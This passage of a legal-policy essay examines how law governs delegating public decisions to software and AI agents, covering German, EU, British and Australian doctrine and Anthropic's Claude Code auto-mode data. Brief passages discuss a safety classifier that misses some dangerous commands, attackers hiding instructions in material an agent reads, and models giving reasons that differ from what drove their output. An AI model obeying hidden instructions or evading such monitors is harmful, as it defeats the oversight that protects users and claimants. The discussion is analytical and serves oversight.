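The judgment led Hesse to amend its law in June 2023 and other states, among them Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, to pass their own laws on data analysis. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, notes that the court had demanded corrections without rejecting the instrument, as in nearly three dozen earlier rulings on the security services' information powers.

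*Information and resources on automated data analysis*, by the civil rights organisation GFF, lists the lawsuits that followed. GFF, which had backed the original complaints, challenged Hesse's new law in June 2024 and Bavaria's in July 2025, and both cases were still pending in June 2026. GFF says that Bavaria's police used their Palantir platform for at least a year with no legal basis, which would fail the first step of the doctrine. Its complaint against Bavaria (GFF, 2025) has a section on the doctrine. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the legislature rewrote its rules in late 2025, and in February 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear GFF's complaint against that state's police act. The state's data protection commissioner doubts that the new rules are lawful either, according to the German news site netzpolitik.org, which collects its reports under *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*.

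The dispute over Hesse's amended law is largely about who sets the software's limits. The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hackers' association, told the Federal Constitutional Court that the law leaves the methods and depth of analysis to the technical implementation (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, 2026). If they are right, the police and their supplier are making choices that the court reserved for parliament. The Greens in Hesse's parliament, who co-sponsored the 2023 amendments, have challenged a later version in the state's own constitutional court (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen im Hessischen Landtag, *Normenkontrollantrag*, 2025).

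Bergemann and Kinz (2026) say in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* that legislatures have made little use of the tools the court offered them, and think the most useful of these is the choice of datasets. Rohrbach (2026) objects in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police leave the question of human control unanswered. Brüning (2026) points out in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* that a separate government draft on criminal investigations would let investigators run such analyses without a judge's prior approval. She fears that the technology will increasingly determine which patterns count as suspicious.

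The doctrine has led to statutes that have often widened police powers. It requires parliament to decide, but a majority can vote for more surveillance within the limits set by fundamental rights.

### What a German statute on autonomy levels would need

Neither Kalkar nor the data-analysis judgment concerned a statute on autonomy levels, so the following is inference from the court's reasoning.

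A system that refuses heating subsidies uses a family's personal data and may deny them money they need to stay warm, so its use would almost certainly need a statutory basis. A tool that only adds up pay slips for an official probably wouldn't need a special statute, and general data protection law would be enough.

For the refusing system, parliament would have to decide the main points itself: which kinds of claim a system may decide, whether it may refuse as well as grant them, what data it may use and when an official must take over. If parliament wanted to allow software that keeps learning from past cases, it should say so openly and provide safeguards. A regulator could then set the test methods, the maximum error rate, the logging rules and perhaps the number of files one official may approve in a day, and would have to publish them. The daily limit is more than an organisational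 detail because it determines whether the official has 96 seconds or ten minutes for a family's file.

The Kalkar decision suggests how parliament could keep such a law up to date. The law might allow automatic grants only where the system's accuracy matches the best that current science and technology can achieve. This wording is open but gives the regulator a clear direction, and the regulator could tighten the requirement every year without a new Act. An instruction to set "appropriate" autonomy levels gives no such direction, and it also leaves the regulator to decide the basic question of whether a machine may refuse anyone at all.

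The comparison with police work is imperfect because the police analyse data in secret, whereas a family is notified of a refusal by post and can go to court, where judges can gradually clarify the statute's vague terms. Parliament could therefore probably leave more to a benefits regulator than to the police. How much more would depend on the benefit. Automated refusals of basic income support look like an essential matter on any reading of the cases, but a court might well accept a less detailed statute for a small one-off heating grant.

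### The European Union's version

The police platforms are also subject to EU law. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) considers them generally high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, which attaches extra duties to such systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the list of high-risk uses in the Act's third annex, so EU law also raises the question of how much a legislature may delegate.

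The EU's rule is written into Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). A legislative act may let the Commission supplement or amend its "non-essential elements", but the essential elements of an area must stay in the act itself. The act must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit, make EU legislation and can reserve the right to revoke the power or block an individual measure.

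*Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2012, shows what counts as essential. The Council had adopted rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency, as a mere supplement to the existing border code. The rules let border guards stop and search ships, apprehend the people on board and take them to a country outside the EU. The European Parliament objected that only the legislature could grant such powers. The court annulled the rules but kept them in force until they were replaced.

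The court gave two reasons. The matter required weighing conflicting interests and making political choices, which is the legislature's job. The powers also allowed such serious interference with people's fundamental rights that the legislature had to be involved. The court rejected the Council's argument that the legislature could decide for itself what was essential, holding that this depends on objective factors that judges can review. The case arose under an older procedure than Article 290, but the distinction between essential and non-essential elements is the same.

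Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list by delegated act. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas the legislature chose, such as education, employment or essential services, and pose a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. The Commission has to consider, among other things, how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it and how easily someone can correct the result. Parliament and the Council can veto an addition.

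The Commission's power to list new high-risk uses would probably survive a challenge, because the legislature has chosen the areas and the level of risk. The Commission could plausibly list software that decides who may have an electricity contract under essential services, if its risks were high enough. Companion chatbots fit none of the eight areas, so listing them would take new legislation. An addition also protects the people affected, whereas the sea-patrol rules created powers to use against them. These two points would probably answer a company's argument that the high-risk label is essential in itself because it triggers most of the Act's heavy duties.

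Deletions are more doubtful because they remove protection. The Act allows them only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. If the Commission took benefit decisions off the list to save governments money, a claimant would have a good argument that it had exceeded its power, based mainly on the Act's conditions and supported by the treaty.

The Act itself requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and this requirement allows several levels of autonomy. Article 7 lets the Commission extend the requirement to more systems, but not set their level of autonomy. For example, the Commission can't use Article 7 to decide that no system may refuse a subsidy without an official's signature.

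### Is "essential" just what the judges say it is?

German lawyers have long joked that a matter is essential if the Constitutional Court thinks so. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, largely concede the point, describing the criteria as neither clear nor exhaustive and the doctrine's scope as an unsolved legal problem.

The charge of circularity is too strong, because the factors give some guidance. Anyone who knew them could have guessed that expelling a pupil needs more from parliament than making her repeat a year. They are much less helpful in intermediate cases, such as the small heating grant. The Court of Justice's "objective factors" don't remove that uncertainty, since a judge still has to decide when an intrusion is serious enough.

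The complaint that judges end up writing the law is harder to answer. The 2023 judgment is so detailed that a ministry could almost draft a bill from it. An expert statement to Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, criticises legislatures for leaving the Constitutional Court to develop security law and then mostly copying its limits into their statutes. That is an odd result for a doctrine meant to make parliament decide. The court can reply that it offered legislatures several ways to make the analysis less intrusive and left the choice to them.

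A vote in parliament also doesn't guarantee a serious debate. netzpolitik.org's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* cites a broadcaster's report that the Greens in Baden-Württemberg accepted police data analysis in exchange for a larger national park in the Black Forest. Such trades are normal in coalitions, and voters can at least hold the parties to account for them, but only if they know what they are judging. Nicklas (2026) argues in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that ministers cannot properly answer to parliament for software that the government doesn't understand well enough.

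### The German, European and American rules compared

| | United States | Germany | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Judges infer it from Article I | Judges infer it, and Article 80 adds written requirements for delegation | Article 290 TFEU states it |
| What makes it stricter | The breadth and importance of the agency's power | Mainly the depth of the intrusion into fundamental rights | Political choices and serious interference with fundamental rights |
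| What the statute needs | An intelligible principle, and clear authorisation for major questions | The essential decisions themselves | The essential elements, and the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegation |
| Use against legislation or rules | Two defeats for federal statutes, both in 1935; more frequent defeats for agency rules | Defeats for school and police rules, among others | Occasional annulment of executive measures |

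American courts would probably uphold the invented law on "appropriate" autonomy levels if it stated a purpose of preventing injury. That would not be enough in Germany, because the law would still not settle whether a machine may refuse a claim. The narrower benefits law should survive in both countries, because Congress or the Bundestag would have made the main choices.

The German doctrine does more than the American major questions doctrine to protect a small group of people whom the state treats harshly. A rule that affected only a few hundred prisoners would hardly count as a major question in the United States, but it could be essential in Germany if it restricted their rights severely enough. American judges also consider an issue's political significance when deciding whether it is "major", while the German court gives no weight to how fiercely people argue about it.

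The doctrines also differ over private companies. Neither requires a developer to get parliament's permission for its product settings. But the Federal Constitutional Court held in Kalkar that where there is reasonable doubt about a technology's safety, all organs of the state must try to recognise the dangers early and counter them. A German claimant could therefore argue that parliament has to act on dangerous AI systems, although the court left it to the political branches to judge whether the danger was likely enough. The American doctrines impose no such duty on Congress.

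## Whether an official may hand a decision to a machine

A statute usually gives a power to a particular person or body. The heating subsidy law, for example, might let "the Secretary of State" award the subsidy in cases of hardship and contain no provision on computers. By default, British law requires whoever receives such a power to use it personally. Passing it on is sub-delegation, which is unlawful unless the statute permits it, expressly or by implication. In 1953 the Court of Appeal applied this rule when it held that a port manager had no power to suspend dockers, although the dock labour board had left that decision to him.

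The rule protects accountability, because if Parliament gives a decision to a minister and somebody else makes it, MPs and judges end up questioning a person who doesn't know the reasons for it.

### Civil servants who act as the minister

In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal accepted that officials may decide for ministers, upholding a wartime requisition order made by an assistant secretary. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have more functions than anyone could attend to personally, and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials do. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, points out that this isn't strictly delegation, because the official acts as the minister's "alter ego" and in law the minister has decided.

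*Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) says courts have since applied *Carltona* generously. Staff of the Benefits Agency and the Highways Agency could act as the minister, because ministers still answered to Parliament for both agencies. But in *Bourgass* the Supreme Court refused to let prison governors use the minister's power to keep a prisoner in segregation beyond 72 hours, because the minister's role was to check the governors. If the law gives a power to a medical officer of health because of his training, he can't leave it to a clerk. A statute can also require the minister to act in person, as the Supreme Court found in *Adams*, a case about an order to detain Gerry Adams without trial.

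Lord Greene's point about workload supports letting software act as the minister too, since no minister could personally decide thousands of subsidy claims. His point about responsibility gives weaker support. A minister can promise to answer for a computer as she does for a clerk, but judges have also expected the person who decides to have suitable seniority or proper qualifications. Software has no rank, and nobody can call it in to explain a decision.

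Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned government lawyers not to assume that *Carltona* covers automated systems. In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025) adds that a statutory permission to delegate to a person may not cover a machine either. He tells officials to ask first whether they have the legal power to make decisions this way. The question may not matter much when a person actively decides each case with AI as an aid. It becomes serious when the person only watches over the system or takes no part, which is the observer level on the five-level scale.

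Parliament can settle the matter by statute, and it has done so for many British benefits. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the Secretary of State's decisions if one of his officers is responsible for its operation. Parliament may have doubted that *Carltona* covered computers, or it may only have wanted to prevent arguments. Either way, an office whose statute has no such clause is in a weaker legal position if it lets a computer decide.

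### The argument that software is only a tool

Another defence avoids *Carltona* altogether. On this view the official hasn't passed on any power, because software is a tool, and using a tool is a way of deciding. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, give the fullest version of it, for American agencies that use machine learning. Their argument has three premises:

1. Officials choose the objective. A machine-learning algorithm needs an objective function, which is a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise, and it can't write its own.
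2. The algorithm only carries out that objective. It has no interests of its own, unlike the private firms that American courts distrust as holders of public power.
3. Officials keep control. They can reject a result, change the specification or switch the system off.

Coglianese and Lehr conclude that the algorithm is legally a measuring instrument. Food safety officials who use a thermometer to work out how cold to store fish haven't delegated anything to the thermometer. They also rely on *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), in which the Federal Communications Commission used audience figures from a private company, Arbitron, to decide who could own which radio stations. The court saw no improper delegation, because the commission alone still judged whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

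They think a system could even lawfully pick the best rule and bring it into force immediately, if officials supplied the options and the objective. They see no constitutional obstacle, because a numerical objective is more precise than the "public interest" standard that satisfies the intelligible principle test.

How well the premises hold depends on the software. In the simplest case, the program applies a fixed table, and applicants get the heating subsidy if their income is below the limit and are refused if it is above. The comparison with a thermometer works well in this case because an official has approved every row, the program adds nothing, and anyone can check a result by hand.

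The table causes a different problem if it also handles the hardship clause by refusing everybody over the limit. Officials with discretion must stay willing to consider unusual cases, and British lawyers call failing to do so fettering. In *Lavender* (1970), a housing minister had a policy of refusing permission for mineral working unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court held that he had stopped exercising his own discretion. The head of a benefits office who installed the table would have done much the same thing, even though she chose every row herself.

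Suppose the office trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases by patterns in past ones, to predict which families deserve help under the hardship clause. Somebody must decide how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments. Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 deserve the money. With a lenient setting, the office refuses 20 deserving families and pays 100 undeserving ones, making 120 errors. With a strict setting, it refuses 80 deserving families and pays 20 undeserving ones, making 100 errors. If the office only wants to minimise errors, it will choose the strict setting, and four times as many deserving families will get nothing. If it counts a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the lenient setting is better, with a weighted error total of 140 against 180.

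People do choose the objective, but that helps the official only if the right people chose it. Coglianese and Lehr themselves assume that authorised government officials specify what the algorithm optimises. Butler quotes research by Veale and Brass which found that ministers and civil servants don't specify the training parameters or data sources of such systems. The assumption may therefore not hold in many offices.

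The thermometer comparison also becomes weaker, because somebody has to decide what counts as hardship, whereas temperature exists regardless of the law. A classifier trained on old files measures what officials used to decide, including their mistakes, and it may have no data on kinds of misfortune they never encountered.

The third kind of software is a language-model agent with access to the office's databases and a one-sentence instruction, written in English, to deal fairly with hardship claims. The developer trained the model for many tasks, and no official has written an objective function for this one. The agent decides which records to open, whether to ask for a letter from the former employer, and how much weight to give that letter.

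In 2017, Coglianese and Lehr could assume that algorithms were unable to write regulatory content from scratch. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) starts from the fact that AI systems can now do the research, analysis and writing that governing consists of. An AI agent has no financial stake in its decisions, so it lacks the motive that makes people distrust private delegates. But Caputo worries that people may be unable to tell whether the agent's decisions serve their interests, which is also the practical reason to distrust a self-interested delegate. The official can still switch the agent off, but that does little for a family whose refusal she discovers only later.

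Coglianese and Lehr can reply that a Secretary may rely on human aides who choose their own means, because she can override them, and that the same should hold for an agent. An aide is a better comparison for an agent than the thermometer, but it gives up part of the original argument, because aides exercise judgement. If an agent resembles an aide, the Secretary has handed over some judgement, and the legal question is on what terms she may do so. *Carltona* answers that question for civil servants.

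Their argument has also lost some support since 2017. They doubted that a court would reject an agency's view that its statute allowed machine learning, because courts then deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so an American judge would now decide independently whether "the Secretary" may use software in this way.

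### Handing power to the software company

Langer (2024), in *Decision-making power and responsibility in an automated administration*, argues that automation involves two delegations, one to the company that develops the software and one to the algorithm, and rejects the view that it involves none. She relies on the principle that limits the delegation and sub-delegation of decisions affecting citizens' rights, so that people can contest those decisions and hold the government accountable for them.

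It is easier to show that officials delegate to the company. *Privatizing Sentencing*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes American judges who use commercial software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The judges know little about how the software works, so they rely on policy choices that its developers made and did not disclose. A judge may sincerely believe she is just using a measuring instrument, even though the company decided what it measures.

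Technical choices can have large political effects even when a public body makes them. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that schools had awarded in place of cancelled exams, lowering 39% of them. Butler notes that the algorithm did not adjust the grades of small classes. Fee-paying schools tend to have small classes, so their pupils benefited from a setting that anyone reading the specification could easily have taken for a statistical detail.

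The delegation to the algorithm is legally stranger, because a program can't hold a power or answer for its use. An official can still give up a decision without anyone else lawfully receiving it. The minister in *Lavender* would still have been at fault if he had bound himself to toss a coin. A defender of the tool argument could object that nobody can delegate to something that isn't a person, but that wouldn't show that the official had kept the decision. In British law, Langer's point may therefore work better as a complaint that the official has abdicated than as a claim that the algorithm now holds the power.

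### Why British courts may miss the important choices

Some lawyers hope the rule against sub-delegation will keep officials in charge of software. Butler thinks the rule has become too permissive to do this, because judges look mainly at who took the final decision. In *Oladehinde*, the House of Lords let immigration officials take the initial decision to deport someone. It accepted that deportation would then gather momentum, but relied partly on the minister seeing the case again before he signed the order. In a later case, the Supreme Court let the Home Office treat a college's acceptance of a foreign student as strong evidence for granting leave to enter the country, because immigration officers still made the final decision.

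On this approach, the official with 96 seconds for each refusal has probably kept the decision, even if she knows nothing about the classifier's error rates. Butler describes how this went badly wrong when the Home Office asked an exam company, ETS, to find cheats among people who had taken its English test for student visas. ETS used voice-recognition software and flagged 97% of 58,000 results. The Home Office relied on that implausible figure to withdraw thousands of visas.

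Focusing on the final decision can also be too strict. Even if a minister personally settled every important feature of a fully automated system, the system would still make the final decisions, and she would still have to show that the law allowed her to leave them to it.

Butler also objects that courts usually treat a power as either wholly delegable or not delegable at all. Because no minister can decide every case, judges infer that she may delegate the whole power, including the few decisions she could easily have made herself. In *Skinner*, the Court of Appeal held that a minister need not personally approve the breath-testing device that police used on drivers, though its accuracy mattered to every motorist in the country. *Adams* confirmed that the seriousness of a decision is relevant, but judges mostly use it to support a conclusion they have already drawn from the words of the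 statute.

*Carltona* makes matters worse by treating officials and private contractors differently. Once officials may use a power, courts will question the choice of official only if it was irrational, but a contractor normally can't use the power at all. A ministry that buys software therefore has a reason to put an official at the end of the process, whether or not she has time to consider the decision.

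Butler finds a better approach in *Noon v Matthews* (2014). The court held that the Conservators, who manage the River Cam in Cambridge, had to set the policy on prosecutions themselves. They had decided to prosecute unlawful punt operators, so they could leave individual cases to their river manager. A minister could divide her work with software in a similar way. She would decide how many wrongful refusals are tolerable and which data the system may use, and the software could then decide individual claims. This would permit more automation than the present rule and give her more control over it, because a senior official can make a dozen design choices but cannot review every claim.

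He doubts that judges will reach this result without legislation. The line between policy and operation is hard to draw, higher courts haven't adopted it, and Parliament has legislated for decades on the assumption that *Carltona* applies. He thinks legislation may have to identify the design choices that officials must make themselves.

Other parts of British administrative law fill some of the gap. Sales suggests that using an automated system could be lawful if the human decision-maker exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. An official with very little time for each case would struggle to show that. Sales also wants courts to check whether the official considered how accurately the system performs in live use and which factors it leaves out.

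A claimant has to prove these failings, however, and judicial review isn't well suited to that. There is usually no cross-examination and no order to disclose documents. The court relies on the public body to explain itself candidly, but even a candid body may be unable to explain much if it doesn't understand its own software.

### The European Union's Meroni doctrine

Under EU law, whether a decision may be delegated depends on how much discretion the delegate receives. In *Meroni* (1958), the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had left two private-law bodies to run a scrap-metal subsidy scheme. The Court of Justice held that the executive could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its own supervision, but not a wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own. It also could not free the delegate from duties that bound the executive itself,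 such as giving reasons.

The court relaxed this in 2014, when it ruled on Britain's challenge to the power of ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, to restrict short selling in a crisis. Luiss Open's *The erosion of a pillar doctrine of EU law* (2020) explains that the court allowed ESMA some discretion, as long as legislation limited that discretion and courts could review its use.

Hofmann (2021), in *An Introduction to Automated Decision-Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, extended this discussion to handing decision-making powers to an automated system, which he calls "cyber-delegation". In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) in EU Public Law*, Hofmann (2024) argues that the more phases of a procedure the software handles, the stronger the case for applying the legal criteria for delegation, though those criteria can also help to assess more limited uses. He also separates the system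 from its individual results, arguing that setting up the system resembles making a rule and should be judged in much the same way as administrative rule-making.

If judges applied *Meroni* to the heating subsidy, the income table would easily pass as a clearly defined executive task. A classifier might pass under the 2014 ruling if legislation fixed its data and error limits and a court could examine the results. An agent with full discretion over the hardship clause would probably fail, because its judgment of hardship would replace the official's. This is an analogy, since *Meroni* concerned bodies with staff and legal personality, and it binds EU institutions rather than a national benefits office. It is still a more useful test than asking who signed last. *Evolving AI-based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) stresses the underlying point that the requirements of legality and accountability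 still apply as the technology changes.

### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian case raises the possibility that a computer's output has no legal effect. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. In 2014 the tax office sent him a letter, which an officer had produced by entering details into a computer template. The letter gave a lump sum he could pay, about A$839,000, which it described as including the interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office then told him that he still owed most of the interest, because the officer had never decided to waive it.

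In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The letter looked like the expression of a conclusion, but the officer had not reached one about the interest. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the law had to adapt to automated systems, and that a public body shouldn't be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had privately thought.

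The software here was trivial, but the reasoning could cause problems when applied to more capable systems. If an agent refuses the subsidy and no official thought about the case, the refusal might not be a decision, and a family that can appeal only against "decisions" might have nothing to appeal. Similarly, a family might be unable to rely on a favourable letter. An official who writes a fixed table could say that she made up her mind in advance about every case it covers, but she could hardly say that about an agent that weighs evidence she has never seen.

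Legislatures can avoid this difficulty by providing that the computer's output counts as the official's decision, as Australian social security law does. Sales expects British courts to face the same question of whether an automated output is a "decision" in the legal sense. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, Bateman (2019) points out that public law by default holds a human responsible for the use of statutory powers, and advises lawyers to be sceptical that anyone can automate such powers until the systems meet public law's standards.

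### Which governance tasks could go to AI systems

Caputo considers a more ambitious transfer, in which AI systems help govern AI. He compares delegating to an advanced AI system with a legislature delegating to an administrative agency. The legislature creates the agency because the agency will know more than the legislature does, but then has to supervise a body that it can't fully understand and that may drift from its purpose.

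He gives three examples of tasks that could go to AI systems under such rules. A system could work out the thresholds at which a developer must evaluate a model's risks thoroughly. It could decide where a company should send its limited red-teamers, the testers who try to make a model misbehave. It could also divide computing power among users, which might one day need the procedural protections that now apply to essential benefits. He would require clear guidance and stated reasons, and a person might still have to accept a threshold or approve a large shift in testing.

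Other matters might be non-delegable because human lives depend on them. Caputo names critical risk thresholds and the military's use of autonomous AI, which he says people should design themselves or at least closely direct and oversee. Thresholds appear on both of his lists, probably because he would let an AI system do the research while a person takes responsibility for the number. That division is sensible, but it works only if the person can disagree with the system.

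### Where an AI system is unlike an agency

The comparison with agencies is more useful for describing the problem, that the supervisor knows less than the delegate, than for finding remedies. Congress can summon the head of an agency or cut its budget, and agency staff can lose their jobs or go to the press. None of this has a close equivalent for a model. An agency also gets its purpose from a public statute, whereas a commercial model's behaviour depends partly on training choices that its developer can change in an update.

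Caputo hopes that procedure can make up for a lack of understanding. American courts that can't judge the science behind a rule can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. But a language model can produce reasons for any result, and those reasons may not be what produced the result. Caputo therefore looks to techniques that examine a model's internal workings or monitor its written reasoning. These techniques might eventually reveal more about a model than anyone can learn about a human official, but a court would need evidence that they work on the system at issue.

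A hundred officials will misread a hardship clause in different ways, and some of their errors will come to light because colleagues disagree. If every office uses the same model, it will make the same error everywhere, with no colleague to notice it. However, an office can test a model on 10,000 old files before using it on new ones, far more than it could ask a recruit to work through. Caputo presents his analysis as preliminary and accepts that administrative law won't fit many of the problems.

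### What an official must do before raising autonomy

Suppose the head of the benefits office wants to drop the signature and let the system decide claims alone. She needs legal power to do this, and a statute that expressly allows it is much safer than an argument from *Carltona*. She also has to check whether the law assigns the decision to a particular person as a safeguard or because of that person's qualifications. If it does, better software won't give her the power to hand the decision over.

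Once she has that power, she should have little trouble automating ordinary grants below the income limit, because they involve no discretion. For hardship claims, someone with the time and authority to change the result must be able to consider unusual cases. She could therefore let the system grant the claims that clearly qualify and send the rest to an official. Fully automating hardship refusals would probably need a statute that expressly permits it.

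She should also make the design choices herself, or have a senior colleague make them, and record the reasons. Those choices include whether redundancy pay counts as income and how many wrongful refusals the office will tolerate to prevent a wrongful payment. British courts don't yet insist on this as part of the rule against sub-delegation, but *Noon* would require it if judges applied that case to software, and it would help her show that she had considered the right things. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* stresses that the office remains accountable even if it buys the system from a company. If the supplier replaces the model a year later, her tests don't cover the new one, and she has to assess it before it sends any letters.

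## Developers and deployers as the ones who set autonomy

Where no law sets an AI system's autonomy level, companies set it through defaults, permissions and contracts. A deployer's administrators can often choose the settings for all its staff.

Suppliers also restrict their customers through usage policies. OpenAI's policies of October 2025, for example, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, medicine and essential government services without human review. A benefits office that built its system on OpenAI's models might have broken its contract by sending refusals unreviewed, even if parliament had authorised it to. But suppliers can rarely check whether customers comply. Anthropic has limited visibility into the systems its customers build, so an agent that seems to act alone may have its work reviewed by a human at a later step.

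### Anthropic changes a default

By default, Claude Code used to ask programmers to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Programmers could avoid the requests by running the agent in an isolated environment, which takes effort to maintain, or by turning off all the checks, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

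On 14 August 2026, a week after announcing the change, Anthropic began replacing manual approval with auto mode as the default in Claude Code on individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This moves the ordinary user most of the way from approver to observer, though she can still interrupt. Administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

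Anthropic's case for the change begins with users approving 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence. The company therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Refusals also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

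The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database were deleted, and that may have made them careless. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent evidence that it can stop attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

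The study also tested only one kind of human review. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections must reflect changes of mind rather than errors, but people seem to engage more with a plan than with the fiftieth command they are asked to approve. An official who must sign 300 refusals a day is in much the same position as the testers late in a session. She might catch more mistakes if the office asked her to review the criteria for refusal and a smaller number of difficult files.

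### Usage data from other agents

To look beyond Claude Code, a single product for programmers, Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The 80% and 73% figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

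Some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence, may do a disproportionate share of the complex work. Nobody planned this pattern, and a legislator who wanted the hardest tasks watched most closely would not have chosen it.

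Comparable data from other companies is scarce. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, in which practitioners reported that the agents they use tend to be simple and supervised. It also cites an analysis of Perplexity usage data, which found mostly productivity and learning tasks. The analysis shows what people delegate, but not how closely they supervise it. Almost half the actions in Anthropic's own sample were software engineering, where mistakes are easier to catch than in a benefits office.

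Anthropic concludes that it is too early for laws to prescribe particular forms of oversight, such as approval of every action, and that they should focus on whether people can monitor a system and intervene effectively. This recommendation suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since it sells long-running agents. The company's evidence on approval fatigue does support holding off on prescribing forms of oversight, but the alternative still requires somebody to define "effectively".

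### How the EU's AI Act divides the task

The AI Act shares responsibility for oversight between developer and deployer, mainly through *Article 14* on human oversight and *Article 26* on the duties of deployers (current text published by the European Commission). Both articles cover only high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as deciding claims to essential public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

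Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The developer can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

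Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system may present a risk, as defined in the Act, even when used as instructed. But the deployer may still organise its own staff and resources as it chooses.

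For the heating subsidy, the developer might supply a screen that shows why the system proposes a refusal, a button for reversing it, and an instruction to have a trained official check refusals. The benefits office would choose and train the official and decide how many files she gets. If she had 96 seconds for each, a claimant could argue that the office had failed to give her the necessary support, and the article sets no minimum time per file that would settle the argument.

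The Act contains much less on whether a machine should be refusing claims at all. Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so it treats the level of autonomy as already chosen. An office might comply either by having an official approve every refusal or by letting the system send refusals that an official can reverse. An off-switch alone would probably not be enough, because people must normally be able to override individual results. Apart from the uses the Act bans, neither article requires anyone to justify automating the task, though other laws may, particularly data protection law.

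The legislature itself set the level of autonomy for biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match, such as one from a face-recognition system, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum if the rule would be disproportionate. The EU could have written a similar rule for benefit refusals, but these two articles contain none.

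### Private bodies write the details

The Act leaves much of what "effectively overseen" means in practice to harmonised standards, technical specifications that private standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume the developer has met the corresponding legal requirement. The standard is voluntary, but the presumption gives developers a strong incentive to follow it.

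A joint committee of two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the AI standards. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards service, listed the human oversight standard as still under development in July 2026. To speed up the work, the two organisations decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if an earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the consultation would then be addressed only in the next version, so an objection to a weak oversight rule might come too late to change the first version.

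Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public can't see the committee's minutes or find out whom its experts work for. The European Commission replied that standardisation is "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". It said that seven of its officials observe the committee, and that it checks finished standards against the law but has no power to interfere with their technical content.

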